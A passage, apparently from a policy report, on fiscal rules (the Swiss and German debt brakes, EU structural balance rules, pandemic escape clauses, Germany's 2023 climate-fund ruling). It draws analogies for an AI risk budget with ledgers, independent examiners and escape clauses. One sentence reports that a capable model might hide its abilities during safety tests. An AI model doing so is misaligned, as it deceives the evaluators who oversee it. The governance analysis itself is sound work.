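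Pfeil and Feld (2016), in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, tried to estimate how much of the improvement was due to the brake. They used a *synthetic control*, which compares a country with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to match it before a policy changed. Their synthetic Switzerland combined 23 countries, with the largest weights on Ireland (29%), Slovakia (24%), the Netherlands (18%) and Israel (15%). Its cyclically adjusted budget balance closely followed Switzerland's from 1995 to 2001. From 2003 to 2007, Switzerland's actual balance was on average 3.7% of GDP better than the synthetic one.

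To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had adopted a debt brake in 2002. Switzerland diverged the most of all 24 countries, relative to how well the method had fitted each one before that year. If the ranking were random, Switzerland would have had a one-in-24 chance of coming first.

The size of the estimate is hard to believe, though. Federal spending was about a tenth of GDP in 2012, so an improvement of 3.7% of GDP would equal more than a third of the federal budget. Part of the problem may be how Pfeil and Feld adjusted for the business cycle. They subtracted the whole output gap from the budget balance, which lowers the balance by 3% of GDP when output is 3% above trend. If federal revenue is a tenth of GDP and grows in line with output, such a boom improves the balance by only about 0.3% of GDP. This overcorrection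 affects both Switzerland and the comparison countries, so it could bias the estimate in either direction.

Sixteen of the 23 comparison countries introduced or changed fiscal rules during the period, or came under the EU's. Pfeil and Feld argued that this probably made their estimate too low, since those rules should have improved the other countries' budgets. They found no clear effect on the debt ratio, partly because Swiss debt was still rising during the transition and the financial crisis later distorted the comparison. Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2018), in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt?*, used the same method and found that the brake had significantly reduced debt. They warned that differences in culture and political institutions might limit what other countries could learn from it.

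### Growth, caution and public support

One rival explanation is that Switzerland was lucky with its economy. GDP grew by 3.1% a year from 2003 to 2012, compared with 2.1% in the previous decade, while federal spending grew at almost the same rate in both periods. The Swiss Federal Council credits the brake with turning the extra revenue into surpluses. But cantons and municipalities also reduced their debt ratios during the boom. Most cantons have debt brakes of their own, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the brakes from that of economic growth.

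Cautious budgeting also helped. Officials underestimated revenue in the boom years before 2009, which kept the ceilings low. Most of the structural surpluses up to 2019 arose because departments spent less than parliament had budgeted. The brake may have encouraged this caution, since a finance ministry that overestimates revenue risks a debit in the compensation account.

Swiss voters may also have wanted lower debt even without the debt brake. *The Swiss Debt Brake*, by Beljean and Geier, describes broad and persistent public support for prudent budgets, and referendums let voters act on it. Pfeil and Feld replied that voters were just as cautious before 2003, so the synthetic control should already account for their influence. That reply is weaker if voters became more worried about debt in the late 1990s, as the 1998 referendum suggests, because the same worry could have produced both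 the brake and the better budgets.

Public support was probably necessary, but a general wish for lower debt had not been enough under the 1958 provision. The brake gave voters and parliament a specific number to enforce.

### A rule that is tighter than its purpose

The constitution requires the federal budget to balance over the long term, which should keep the debt stable in francs. In practice the rule tends to reduce the debt, because parliament cannot add money that departments leave unspent to a later budget. If parliament always budgets up to the ceiling and departments underspend by the same amount each year, the debt falls by ten times that amount over a decade, assuming that good and bad years cancel out.

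Critics see this as needless austerity. Gross (2023) calls it "austerity hell" in *Debt brake*, an article for the Swiss organisation Alliance Sud. The Federal Council acknowledged in 2013 that unspent appropriations would keep reducing the debt, and considered aiming for stable debt instead. It kept the rule because lower debt saves interest and leaves more room to borrow in a crisis.

Growing spending commitments are a harder test for the debt brake. Because the law fixes much pension and other social spending, short-term cuts tend to fall on defence, research and agriculture. An ageing population therefore makes it harder to pay for a larger army without higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. In March 2026 the Federal Finance Administration expected the 2027 budget to be only CHF 185 million below the ceiling, or about 0.2% of 2024 federal spending. The costs of supporting refugees from Ukraine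 will also return to the ordinary budget in 2027, after several years as extraordinary spending.

### A ledger for AI risk

If an AI risk budget had separate annual limits, an overrun in one year would not reduce the next year's allowance. Suppose a developer is allowed to add 0.020 percentage points of risk a year and adds 0.026. If the limit resets, it can add another 0.020 the following year. With a ledger that carries the extra 0.006 forward, regulators could reduce its allowance to 0.018 for each of the next three years. Taking less risk later would not undo the risk already taken, but it could keep the total for the decade within the limit.

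A ledger deducts each overrun from later years' allowances, so a developer tempted to exceed its allowance knows it will have less for its next model. This matters most when the penalty for a single overrun is small. The deduction would have to follow the model and the business if another company bought them, because otherwise a developer could escape it by reorganising.

One weakness of carrying deviations forward is that whoever keeps the record can also erase it. The American pay-as-you-go scorecards carried costs forward too, and Congress repeatedly cleared them. Switzerland's parliament extended the deadline for making up the pandemic shortfall but refused to cancel the shortfall against old surpluses. AI regulators could likewise allow more time to offset an overrun in an emergency but forbid anyone to delete it from the record.

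It is less clear what to do with unused allowance. Letting developers save it would reward caution and remove the incentive to use up an allowance before it expires. But a developer could build up false credits by underestimating its risk, then use them all on one dangerous release. A safer version of the Swiss approach would let developers use credits, up to a modest maximum, to offset later corrections, but never to cover a planned excess.

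Carrying deviations forward requires figures that officials can settle after the fact. Switzerland knows its revenue and spending once the year is over, even if it must still estimate trend output. An AI regulator has no equivalent, because a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of how large the risk was. An independent examiner could instead re-estimate each release's risk after a fixed period, say a year, using evidence that was not available at release, such as how many people used the model, how often its safeguards failed and which new capabilities testers found. The difference from the original estimate would go into the ledger.

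If the examiner changed its estimation method, it should record the effect separately and apply the new method to every developer. Otherwise a developer could lobby for a method that turned its past overruns into credits, much as redating Britain's economic cycle turned a deficit into a surplus.

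## Structural balance rules, 2005 to 2019: limits on a quantity nobody can observe

The Swiss debt brake uses an estimate of trend output to set how much the government may borrow in a weak year. From 2005 the EU made a similar estimate central to its own rules, and Germany built its 2009 debt brake around one. Both limited the structural balance, which is the budget balance adjusted for the business cycle and one-off items. Economists have to estimate the structural balance because it does not appear in any government's accounts, and they often revise their estimates years later.

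### Why Europe adjusted for the cycle

In a recession, tax revenue falls and unemployment benefits cost more, so the deficit grows even if ministers do nothing. A government close to the EU's 3% limit would then have to cut spending or raise taxes, making the recession worse. Economists call this *procyclical* policy, and Marinheiro (2008) notes that critics had constantly accused the Stability and Growth Pact of forcing it on governments. In a boom, the same limit is too lenient, because temporary revenue can make a permanent tax cut look affordable.

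The 2005 reform kept the 3% limit but set each country's medium-term target as a structural balance. In October 2011, during the debt crisis, euro-area leaders called on all euro countries to write a requirement for structurally balanced budgets into their constitutions or equivalent laws by the end of 2012, according to the Bundesbank's *Public finances* (2011).

Leaving aside one-off items, the calculation is:

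Structural balance = actual balance − (sensitivity × output gap)

The output gap is negative when the economy produces less than it sustainably could. The sensitivity is how much the budget balance, as a percentage of GDP, changes when the output gap changes by one percentage point.

Suppose a country has a deficit of 3% of GDP, an output gap of −2% and a sensitivity of 0.5. Its structural balance is −3 − (0.5 × −2) = −2, a structural deficit of 2% of GDP. Officials attribute the other 1% to the weak economy. If a rule allows a structural deficit of 2%, the government has complied.

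Suppose economists later conclude that the economy was producing all it sustainably could that year. The gap was therefore zero, and the structural deficit was 3%. The government borrowed 1% of GDP too much, although it met the limit according to the figures it had at the time.

### The original German debt brake

The Bundesbank's *The debt brake in Germany* (2011) describes how the 2009 rule worked. Outside emergencies, the federal government could run a structural deficit of up to 0.35% of GDP, and the states could not run one. To calculate the federal structural deficit, officials took federal borrowing and removed loans, asset sales and the *cyclical component*, which is the output gap multiplied by the sensitivity of the federal budget. Leaving out asset sales closed one of the loopholes in the old golden rule. The law also required surpluses in good years to match any extra borrowing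 in bad ones.

Germany's control account, like the Swiss compensation account, recorded each year's deviation from the limit. The constitution required the government to reduce a debit above 1.5% of GDP, and the implementing law lowered this threshold to 1%. Above the threshold, the government's borrowing limit fell by the excess or by 0.35% of GDP, whichever was smaller, but only in years when the government expected the economy to grow faster than its potential. A debit of 1.5% of GDP would take at least two such years to fall to 1%.

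The control account corrected for overspending but not for most errors in the output gap. Officials did not fully re-estimate the gap after the year ended. If growth was weaker than forecast, they treated the whole difference as cyclical, even if potential output had also been lower than they thought. They made the final entry on 1 September of the following year, so later revisions to potential output did not affect the account.

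The federal limit took full effect in 2016, and the states had until 2020. From 2011 the federal government had to reduce its 2010 structural deficit in equal steps, so a higher starting figure allowed more borrowing in every year of the transition. The 2010 budget had planned for a structural deficit of €66.5 billion. By early summer the government expected €53 billion, and the final figure was below €40 billion, but the government kept €53 billion as its starting point. The Bundesbank calculated that, under the government's plans, the resulting generous limits would add more than €40 billion of credits to the control account between 2012 and 2015. The government could use those credits to absorb overruns, but not to plan larger deficits.

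### How well first estimates hold up

Output gaps are hard to estimate because nobody can measure what an economy could sustainably produce. A simple method draws a smooth trend through past GDP. The EU's method combines estimates of labour, capital and productivity, after smoothing some of the data. With both methods, the most recent years are the hardest to judge. In 2007, fast growth could look like a lasting rise in an economy's potential, but after the crash the same growth looked more like a boom.

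Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, compared the output-gap estimates that several methods would have produced at the time with later ones. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves, and they were persistent, so an error in one year tended to continue into the next. Most of the problem came from the difficulty of identifying the trend at the end of a data series, and only a minor part came from corrections to published GDP. Adding information about inflation did not make the estimates more reliable.

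Kempkes (2012), in *Cyclical adjustment in fiscal rules*, compared early and final estimates of the output gap for 15 EU countries from 1996 to 2011. The early estimates tended to make economies look weaker than the final ones did, which made structural deficits look smaller. Random errors would let a government borrow too much in some years and too little in others, but errors in this direction repeatedly allow too much borrowing. If the early gap is too low by one percentage point every year and the budget's sensitivity to the gap is 0.5, a government can borrow an extra 5% of GDP over a decade while meeting its limit every year.

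The bias may be smaller in other periods, because the period Kempkes studied ended soon after the financial crisis, which led economists to revise their view of the preceding boom. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* found that the American central bank's estimates had a similar bias in the 1980s, which had since disappeared. But the revisions were still as large as the gap itself.

Estimates made at the same time can also differ widely. In autumn 2011 the German government, the European Commission and a group of German research institutes all used the EU's method to estimate Germany's output gap for that year. Their economic forecasts were similar, but their output gap estimates differed by 1.7 percentage points. The table applies each estimate to the deficit of about 1% of GDP that the Bundesbank expected for Germany that year, assuming a sensitivity of 0.5.

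| Estimate by | Output gap | Structural deficit |
|---|---|---|
| German government | −0.7% | 0.65% of GDP |
| European Commission | 0% | 1.0% of GDP |
| Research institutes | +1% | 1.5% of GDP |

The government's own estimate favoured it most. This does not prove manipulation, but the Bundesbank warned that small modelling choices, which are very hard to justify objectively, could change the result.

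### Changing the method

A government can also gain borrowing room by changing its method, as Britain did when it redated its economic cycle. The European Commission revised its procedure in 2010, and Germany adopted the new version during the transition to its debt brake. The new method attributed more of the deficit to the business cycle, so the same budget had a smaller structural deficit. But the German government did not recalculate its starting point for 2010, which was therefore up to €5 billion too high.

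An extra €5 billion at the starting point, shrinking in equal steps to zero in 2016, allowed €12.5 billion of additional borrowing over the five years in between. The government had little immediate use for it because its deficits were already well below the ceilings. The Commission had started the change in method, so Germany did not invent it to suit itself. Germany gained by measuring the starting point with one method and later deficits with another.

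Italy's government made the opposite complaint, that the Commission underestimated the country's potential output and so overstated its structural deficit. By 2019 the Commission put Italy's output gap close to zero, although about a tenth of the workforce was unemployed and the economy was still smaller than in 2008. High unemployment had lasted so long that the method treated most of it as permanent. Defenders of the estimate replied that Italian productivity had stagnated since well before the crisis, so the economy might have had little spare capacity.

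The argument mattered because, at a sensitivity of 0.5, an output gap of −3% instead of zero would have reduced Italy's structural deficit by about 1.5% of GDP. Italy had an obvious interest in the lower deficit figure, but that figure could still have been correct. A method that is too lenient during a boom can become too strict after a long slump, because its estimate of potential output falls along with actual output.

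### The case for adjusting anyway

Defenders of structural rules argue that ignoring the cycle is worse than estimating it badly. Suppose a government with a structural deficit of 2% of GDP enters a recession with an output gap of −4%. If each point of the gap adds 0.5% of GDP to the deficit, the actual deficit rises to 4%, and a 3% limit would require cuts of 1% of GDP in the middle of the recession. A structural rule would not require those cuts because it excludes the recession's estimated effect on the deficit. Even if officials estimated the gap at −3%, the rule would still allow for three-quarters of that effect.

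A limit on the actual deficit works like a structural limit that always assumes an output gap of zero. In a severe recession that assumption is plainly wrong, and even a rough estimate is better. The case for estimating the gap is weaker in ordinary years. If revisions are typically as large as the gap, the first estimate is on average about as far from the final figure as zero would have been.

Structural rules also gave less protection in recessions than their designers had hoped. Aldama and Creel (2021), in *Real-time fiscal policy responses in the OECD from 1997 to 2018*, studied 19 countries using the data governments had when they made their plans, and found that policy was procyclical in downturns and roughly neutral in upturns. Carnazza and Tomasone, in *A time-varying approach to assessing fiscal cyclicality*, found a procyclical bias in the euro area's peripheral countries between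 1995 and 2019. Neither result shows what would have happened under a limit on actual deficits alone, which might have required even larger cuts. The EU replaced annual structural targets with spending paths in 2024.

### Estimating the risk from AI

The probability of an AI catastrophe is even harder to observe than an output gap. Researchers have to infer it from tests of what a model can do, how often its safeguards fail and who might misuse it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, analysed the first version of the AI developer Anthropic's safety policy as a measurement model. The policy used test results and other evidence to assign each AI system a safety level, as a proxy for a risk that nobody could measure directly. Kasirzadeh asked whether the levels matched the real risk and whether different evaluators would assign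 the same ones. Evaluators could disagree even if they shared a method, as Germany's three output gaps for 2011 show.

Early estimates of AI risk may well be too low. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that a test reveals only what testers got a model to do, and users may later get it to do more. A highly capable model might also hide its abilities during a test, and developers have a commercial reason to report low risks. Collman and colleagues believe superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but their point about testing does not depend on that belief.

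Developers' policies have done little to counter this bias. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve developers a median score of 17% for analysing and evaluating risk. A developer that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 39%, the lowest figure of the four areas they assessed. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them. xAI's 2025 framework allowed a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but the Future of Life Institute found that this limit was not tied to any specific threat scenario.

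### Independent estimates, fixed methods and safety margins

Even an independent examiner can make errors that all experts share. Kempkes found the same bias in estimates by the EU, the IMF and the OECD, although none of them was the government whose borrowing was at stake. Likewise, an honest examiner of an AI model will miss a dangerous ability if the standard tests don't detect it.

Regulators could also fix the estimation method in advance, so that nobody could change it to make a particular model pass. But a fixed method soon becomes outdated, and AI changes much faster than an economy. They could allow revisions once a year, with immediate changes only for newly discovered dangers. Each revision should cover past risks as well as new ones, because Germany's transition shows what happens if officials update only one side of the comparison.

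A safety margin is the only one of these remedies that allows for errors nobody has found yet. The Bundesbank advised German governments to plan their borrowing well below the legal ceiling, because unexpected revenue shortfalls could otherwise force sudden cuts. It also proposed a separate account for cyclical components, to show whether supposedly temporary deficits cancelled out over time. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's code of practice for AI developers already calls for margins that allow for uncertainty and failed safeguards.

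For an AI risk budget, regulators could set the margin from the record of past revisions. If later estimates averaged 1.5 times the original ones, the examiner would multiply each new estimate by 1.5. That would correct a consistent bias but not the uncertainty about each model. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that an inaccurate estimate can still be useful if economists also state how uncertain it is. An examiner could therefore report a range and count its upper end against the developer's budget.

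Suppose the best estimate of the risk from a release is 0.010 percentage points, with a range from 0.003 to 0.030. The upper end exceeds the annual allowance of 0.020, so the developer cannot release the model yet. If further tests narrow the range to 0.006–0.014, the developer can release it, even though the best estimate has not changed. This would reward developers for learning more about their models. Counting the upper end for every release would overstate the total if the errors were unrelated, but estimates made with the same method probably share some errors.

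A margin restricts developers more as uncertainty grows. If the true risk could be ten times the estimate, a developer could plan to use only 0.002 points a year, which might rule out nearly every valuable release. Developers would then press regulators to shrink the margin, and some of them would be right that their models were safe. A margin would also achieve little if developers made the estimates themselves, because they could lower their estimates to offset it. A risk budget should therefore require developers to stay below their allowances by a margin based on past errors, and an independent examiner should make the estimates using a method fixed in advance.

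## Suspensions and special funds, 2020 to 2023

A structural rule leaves room for extra borrowing in an ordinary recession, but nobody had designed one for a pandemic. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies and borrowed to support the people and companies affected. By April the IMF expected deficits in advanced economies to grow by an average of 7.7% of GDP in one year. Many governments could not borrow that much within their limits, so they used escape clauses or suspended their rules by other means.

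Governments later faced harder decisions about how long the emergency lasted and what they could spend emergency credit on. Germany's government tried to spend unused pandemic credit on climate programmes, but the constitutional court stopped it in 2023.

### Escape clauses before and after 2020

Governments rarely used escape clauses before the pandemic. According to Alonso and colleagues, an average of 1.6 countries had an active clause each year from 2010 to 2019. The Bahamas activated its clause after Hurricane Dorian, and Iceland after its airline went bankrupt. In 2020, about 50 countries activated a clause or temporarily suspended a rule.

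Many countries that activated escape clauses were slow to return to their limits. Clauses were active in 52 countries in 2020, 48 in 2021, 38 in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. The EU's clause expired at the end of 2023, which probably explains much of the drop in 2024. Clauses that specify how long a suspension may last allow an average of 1.7 years, up from one year in 2000.

The power to invoke an escape clause may lie with the finance minister or cabinet, parliament, an independent fiscal institution or a body such as the EU. In Azerbaijan a presidential decree is enough. In Kenya and Mongolia the government needs parliament's approval, and Ireland and Panama also take account of their fiscal councils' opinions. Some clauses have a numerical trigger, such as a fall in growth of a given size, while others only describe the kind of event that qualifies. Many clauses still do not require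 a published plan for returning to the limit.

Early in the pandemic, IMF economists Gbohoui and Medas recommended in *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks* that an escape clause state who may invoke it and how the government returns to the limit, cover only events outside the government's control, and provide for independent checks and clear communication with the public. They also wanted extra borrowing to match the cost of dealing with the crisis. Brazil's government came fairly close to these recommendations when it asked Congress to declare a "public calamity", giving reasons, an estimate of the economic damage and an end date.

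Governments can bypass a strict escape clause. Panama's law capped the extra deficit at 2% of GDP for 2020, so the National Assembly passed a new law that allowed more. Peru's clause set conditions for returning to the rule, and the government avoided them by suspending the rule by decree for two years.

### The European clause and its extensions

The EU's general escape clause, created in 2011, lets all member states deviate from their normal budget requirements during a severe downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. The EU activated it in March 2020 without setting an end date.

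In March 2021 the Commission announced that it would keep the clause active until the start of 2023. According to EU Reporter's *Relaxation of fiscal rules extended to start of 2023*, the main test for ending the suspension would be whether economic activity had returned to its level at the end of 2019, which outsiders could check.

In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission recommended keeping the clause active until the end of 2023, this time for a different reason: "heightened uncertainty and strong downside risks" (Agence Europe, *European Commission recommends maintaining freeze on Stability and Growth Pact*, 2022). Commission Vice-President Valdis Dombrovskis said that this did not give governments carte blanche to run up debts (Table.Media, *Brussels postpones the debt problem*, 2022). But uncertainty is a much weaker test than a level of output, because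 some uncertainty always exists.

The expected recession did not come. The European Commission's *Fiscal policy guidance for 2024* (March 2023) forecast growth of 0.8% for 2023 and noted that unemployment was at a record low. The clause stayed active for another nine months, although its legal basis was a severe downturn. The extension was reasonable when the Commission proposed it in May 2022, because the Commission could not have known how the energy crisis would turn out, but extending the clause for a whole year without an interim review was a mistake. The IMF later warned that extensions beyond the initial shock undermine the credibility of fiscal rules.

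The clause also did not restrict extra borrowing to crisis measures. Governments' energy support cost a net 1.2% of EU GDP in 2022, and the Commission estimated that more than 70% of the money went to measures that were not well targeted at vulnerable households and companies. Some of this spending would have happened under the normal limits, but governments had less reason to be selective while they were suspended.

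When the clause expired, the old rules did not fully return. The Commission considered it inappropriate to return to its 2015 to 2020 table of required budget adjustments, and the EU adopted new rules in 2024. The EU has since let countries use a separate national escape clause for defence.

### Germany's emergency clause

Germany's clause is stricter as written. It covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are beyond the government's control and substantially harm public finances. A majority of all Bundestag members, not just those present, must vote to exceed the normal borrowing limit, and parliament must adopt a plan to repay the extra debt within an appropriate period.

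The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 November 2023* (2023) explains what counts as an emergency. A sudden shock to the economy counts, and a welcome event with a very high cost, such as German reunification, can also count. An ordinary recession does not, because the debt brake already adjusts for the business cycle. A crisis that the government caused or could have foreseen long in advance does not count either.

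The Bundestag declared an emergency for the first time on 25 March 2020. The original 2020 budget contained no net borrowing, but two supplementary budgets authorised about €218 billion. For 2021 parliament authorised about €180 billion, then raised this to €240 billion in the spring. The parliamentary budget committee calculated that the higher figure exceeded the normal limit by almost €209 billion.

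### Saving emergency credit in a special fund

Permission to borrow under the emergency clause lapses at the end of the year. A special fund outside the ordinary budget seemed to offer a way around this. The government could transfer unused permission to the fund, count it as borrowing in the emergency year, and raise and spend the money later.

Suppose the normal borrowing limit is 10 a year. During an emergency, parliament suspends the limit and authorises borrowing of 60, but the government needs only 40 and moves the other 20 into a fund.

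| | Emergency year | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on borrowing | Suspended | 10 |
| Borrowing counted for the year | 60 | 10 |
| Actual borrowing | 40 | 30 |

In the second year the government borrows three times the limit and still complies with it. The accounts show the correct total over both years, but they record 20 of it in the first year, when no limit applied.

During 2021 it became clear that Germany would not need the additional €60 billion in credit for the pandemic. A coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats took office that December and moved all of it into the Energy and Climate Fund, later renamed the Climate and Transformation Fund. According to the industry federation BDI, the fund supports projects including electric mobility, railways and buildings.

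The government carried out the transfer through a second supplementary budget for 2021. It left total authorised borrowing at €240 billion, but added €25 billion to expected revenue and cut €35 billion from expected spending, which freed €60 billion for the fund. The fund's volume rose from €42.7 billion to €102.7 billion. The Bundestag passed the law on 27 January 2022 and backdated it to 1 January 2021.

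### The challenge and the ruling

A quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Constitutional Court to review a federal law. The Bundestag had 736 members, so the opposition needed 184, and 197 members from the Christian Democratic group (CDU/CSU) brought the case. They did not have to show that the transfer had harmed them personally.

In November 2022 the judges declined to block the money while they considered the case, because they thought blocking it would clearly do more harm than letting the government use it. A year later they declared the whole law void. They gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023).

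The government had not shown that the pandemic justified the spending. The judges accepted that COVID-19 was an emergency and left parliament considerable freedom to choose its response. They would not ask whether the borrowing was necessary or whether higher taxes would have been better. But the government's use of the credit had to have a plausible causal link to the emergency, and parliament had to explain that link. The explanation had to become more detailed as the crisis went on, since legislators had more time to think and could see what earlier measures had achieved.

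The government argued that companies had cancelled many investments during the pandemic and that public money for climate projects would encourage them to invest again. The judges found this argument insufficient after almost two years of crisis. The government had not explained what the fund had achieved with an earlier transfer in 2020, or why it had not used the €60 billion that it had called necessary in the spring. The fund had existed since 2010, and its programmes had not prevented or limited the effects of the crisis. A government may not use a suspension of the debt brake to pay for its general policies.

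The transfer also separated the borrowing from the year of the emergency. The judges held that the government must use emergency credit in the year for which parliament authorised it, and that the ordinary budget and special funds of this kind count as a single unit under the debt brake. Otherwise a government could authorise far more borrowing than it needed while the limit was suspended and "save up" the rest. If an emergency continues, parliament can declare it again for the next year and authorise what is needed then. The judges gave parliament no discretion to depart from this year-by-year rule.

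Finally, parliament passed the law too late. A supplementary budget changes the government's plans for the rest of the year, so parliament must pass it before the year ends. By January 2022, nobody could change what the government had spent in 2021. The government could have put money for climate investment in the 2022 budget, where the borrowing would have counted toward that year's limit.

The same court had upheld the 2004 budget under the vaguer exception in the old golden rule. In 2023 the judges explained that the newer wording was narrower and so easier for a court to enforce. This time the court could also still undo the transfer.

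### The hole in the budget

The ruling immediately removed €60 billion from the climate fund. The money was part of the government's plans for several years, and Clean Energy Wire reported that the decision would affect the government's entire budget planning. A budget freeze followed. The legal publication Conventus Law warned that semiconductor makers, hydrogen producers, energy-intensive companies and people renovating buildings might not receive subsidies they were relying on.

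The court's reasoning also threatened other special funds, including those for energy support and for rebuilding after the 2021 floods. The government therefore needed a new legal basis for credit it had already used in 2023. PwC Deutschland's *Nach dem Urteil aus Karlsruhe* (2023) reported that the cabinet approved a supplementary budget on 27 November. Parliament had less than five weeks to pass it within the year. It did, and it declared another emergency, which made 2023 the fourth year in a row that Germany used its escape clause. Although the ruling stopped the government from saving emergency credit for later years, it did not prevent an emergency declaration in December for money spent since January.

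For 2024 the coalition returned to the normal limit and had to find savings and extra revenue. The parties had formed the coalition partly because the €60 billion let them fund climate policy without raising taxes or changing the debt brake. Without that money, they had to argue about climate spending, taxes and the debt brake. The dispute continued into the next budget, and the coalition collapsed in November 2024. The ruling contributed to the collapse, as did the weak economy and the parties' many other disagreements. In 2025 Germany amended its constitution to allow, among other things, a €500 billion infrastructure fund.

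### Was the ruling too rigid?

Critics of the ruling argue that crises don't fit into calendar years. A company deciding whether to build a low-carbon steel plant needs to know that its subsidy will still exist in four years, and an annual vote can't guarantee that. The government similarly argued in court that it had to make commitments immediately that would require payments later. The legal scholar Waldhoff, in *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, also calls the resulting timeframe for spending the money "rather strict".

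An annual deadline can also cause waste. A ministry that will lose its emergency credit on 31 December has a reason to spend the money in the autumn, whether or not the spending is useful.

The judges answered that parliament could declare a long emergency again each year. This leaves investors with some risk, but it makes legislators check whether the emergency still exists. The ruling still lets emergency credit pay for prevention and for the indirect effects of a crisis, and parliament can choose any suitable measure without proving that it is the cheapest. The government lost because it explained its choice poorly and recorded the borrowing in the wrong year, neither of which was necessary to fight the pandemic.

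Others welcomed the decision. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations (2025) gave it a prize for the most intergenerationally just "law" of the parliamentary term. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Exceptional emergency situation also in 2023* argued that moderate debt leaves room to borrow in the next crisis, though the Stiftung is close to the party that brought the case.

The criticism is strongest as an objection to the debt brake itself. If Germany needed more public investment for a decade, an emergency clause was the wrong way to pay for it. After the ruling, the government had to argue openly for a higher limit.

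### An escape clause for AI risk

An AI risk budget would need an escape clause as well. Suppose criminals use an AI system to break into hospital networks in several countries. A developer has an unreleased model that could find and repair the flaws they are exploiting, but releasing it would add 0.010 percentage points of risk, and the developer has already used its 0.020 points for the year. The developer has a good case for an exception, but it also has a commercial reason to want one.

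The experience of 2020 to 2023 suggests that an escape clause should have an outside trigger, a decision-maker who does not benefit from its use, and an expiry date, and that it should be used only for the emergency. Unused permission should lapse, and someone should have the right to challenge the exception in court.

The rules should list the events that count as emergencies, and somebody outside the industry should confirm that one has happened. For instance, a national cybersecurity agency could report that attacks had disabled a certain number of hospitals. A rival's new model should not count, because competition is as normal in the industry as recessions are in an economy, and regulators should allow for it when they set the limit. A shortage should not count either if the developer caused it by using its allowance early in the year.

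The developer could request an exception, but an independent regulator should decide whether to grant it. A government whose own companies lead the industry may also benefit from an exception, so it should not be able to grant one alone.

The permission might last 90 days. Before each renewal, the regulator should require fresh evidence that the emergency continues and an account of what the first release achieved, with more detail each time. An expiry date works only if the developer can withdraw the model, which it cannot do once people have downloaded it. The clause should therefore cover only access that the developer can end, such as access to a model running on its own servers.

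It should also limit who gets that access. In this example, the hospitals' security teams could use the model, but the developer's ordinary customers could not. If the restricted release used only 0.004 points, the remaining 0.006 would lapse. If the developer could save them, it would start the next year with an allowance 30% above normal and would have a reason to exaggerate every emergency. The 0.004 points it used should go on its record, much as emergency spending goes on the Swiss amortisation account, and the developer should offset them in later years.

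These conditions could take too long to meet while hospitals are under attack, and Peru's experience shows what can happen when a clause is too demanding. The regulator should therefore have to decide within a day or two, using criteria it published in advance, and could examine the details after access begins. But there is less reason to be generous than in 2020. Borrowing often helps remedy an economic crisis, whereas releasing a more dangerous model may make an AI emergency worse, so the regulator should expect to refuse most requests.

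The right to sue matters because an exception may suit both the developer and the regulator that grants it. A law that let only injured people sue would be useless, since nobody can show an injury from a catastrophe that has not happened. The German procedure avoids this problem by giving the right to a large enough minority of legislators. An AI law could do the same and extend the right to participating governments and the examiner who estimates the risk.

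The German court took 19 months to decide and let the government use the fund in the meantime. The court could still cancel the credit afterwards, but no court can undo harm that a model has already caused. Judges hearing a challenge to an AI exception would therefore need to rule within days and have the power to suspend access while they considered the case.

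## The EU reform of 2024 and its first tests

After the general escape clause expired at the end of 2023, EU governments replaced annual structural targets with limits on the growth of public spending, which a finance ministry can observe and largely control. The main law is Regulation 2024/1263, the European Parliament and Council's regulation on the *effective coordination of economic policies and on multilateral budgetary surveillance* (2024). It entered into force on 30 April 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1263* (2024). The treaty limits of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt stayed the same.

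### From a debt projection to a spending ceiling

The rules are meant to keep public debt sustainable, but a government cannot set its debt ratio directly. Suppose a country owes 100% of GDP and pays 3% interest, while its GDP grows by 3% a year, inflation included. If it runs a surplus of 1% of GDP before interest, its debt ratio falls to 99%. If GDP grows by only 1%, the same surplus leaves the ratio at about 101%, so a government can deliver the surplus it promised and still miss its debt target.

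The reform therefore uses debt to work out how fast spending may grow, and then judges the government on its spending. For a country above either treaty limit, the Commission projects debt and calculates how much the budget must improve over four years for debt to keep falling during the following decade, or stay below 60% of GDP, without further savings. The projection has to hold under several unfavourable assumptions, such as higher interest rates. In a simulation with random shocks, debt must also have at least a 70% chance of falling over the five years after the adjustment.

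Two safeguards apply even if the projection would allow more borrowing. Countries with debt above 90% of GDP must reduce it by an average of one percentage point a year, and those between 60% and 90% by half a point. Countries must also aim for a structural deficit of no more than 1.5% of GDP, to leave a margin below the 3% limit. Until they reach it, they must improve their structural balance before interest by 0.4% of GDP a year.

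The Commission then converts the required improvement into a *net expenditure path*, a ceiling on spending growth for each year. Suppose the economy can sustainably grow by 4% a year including inflation, public spending is 45% of GDP, and the budget must improve by 0.5% of GDP a year. Spending that grew by 4% would only keep pace with the economy. To save 0.5% of GDP, the government has to limit spending growth to 2.9%, about 1.1 points lower. The 4% is as hard to estimate as an output gap, but officials estimate it once for the whole plan, so later revisions don't change what the government may spend.

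The government submits a plan containing its path and can argue, with evidence, for a different path from the Commission's. Finance ministers in the Council then adopt the path. A government that commits to suitable reforms and investment can spread the adjustment over seven years instead of four, with a lower minimum improvement of 0.25% of GDP a year. A newly elected government may ask for a new plan, which could be looser than the old one.

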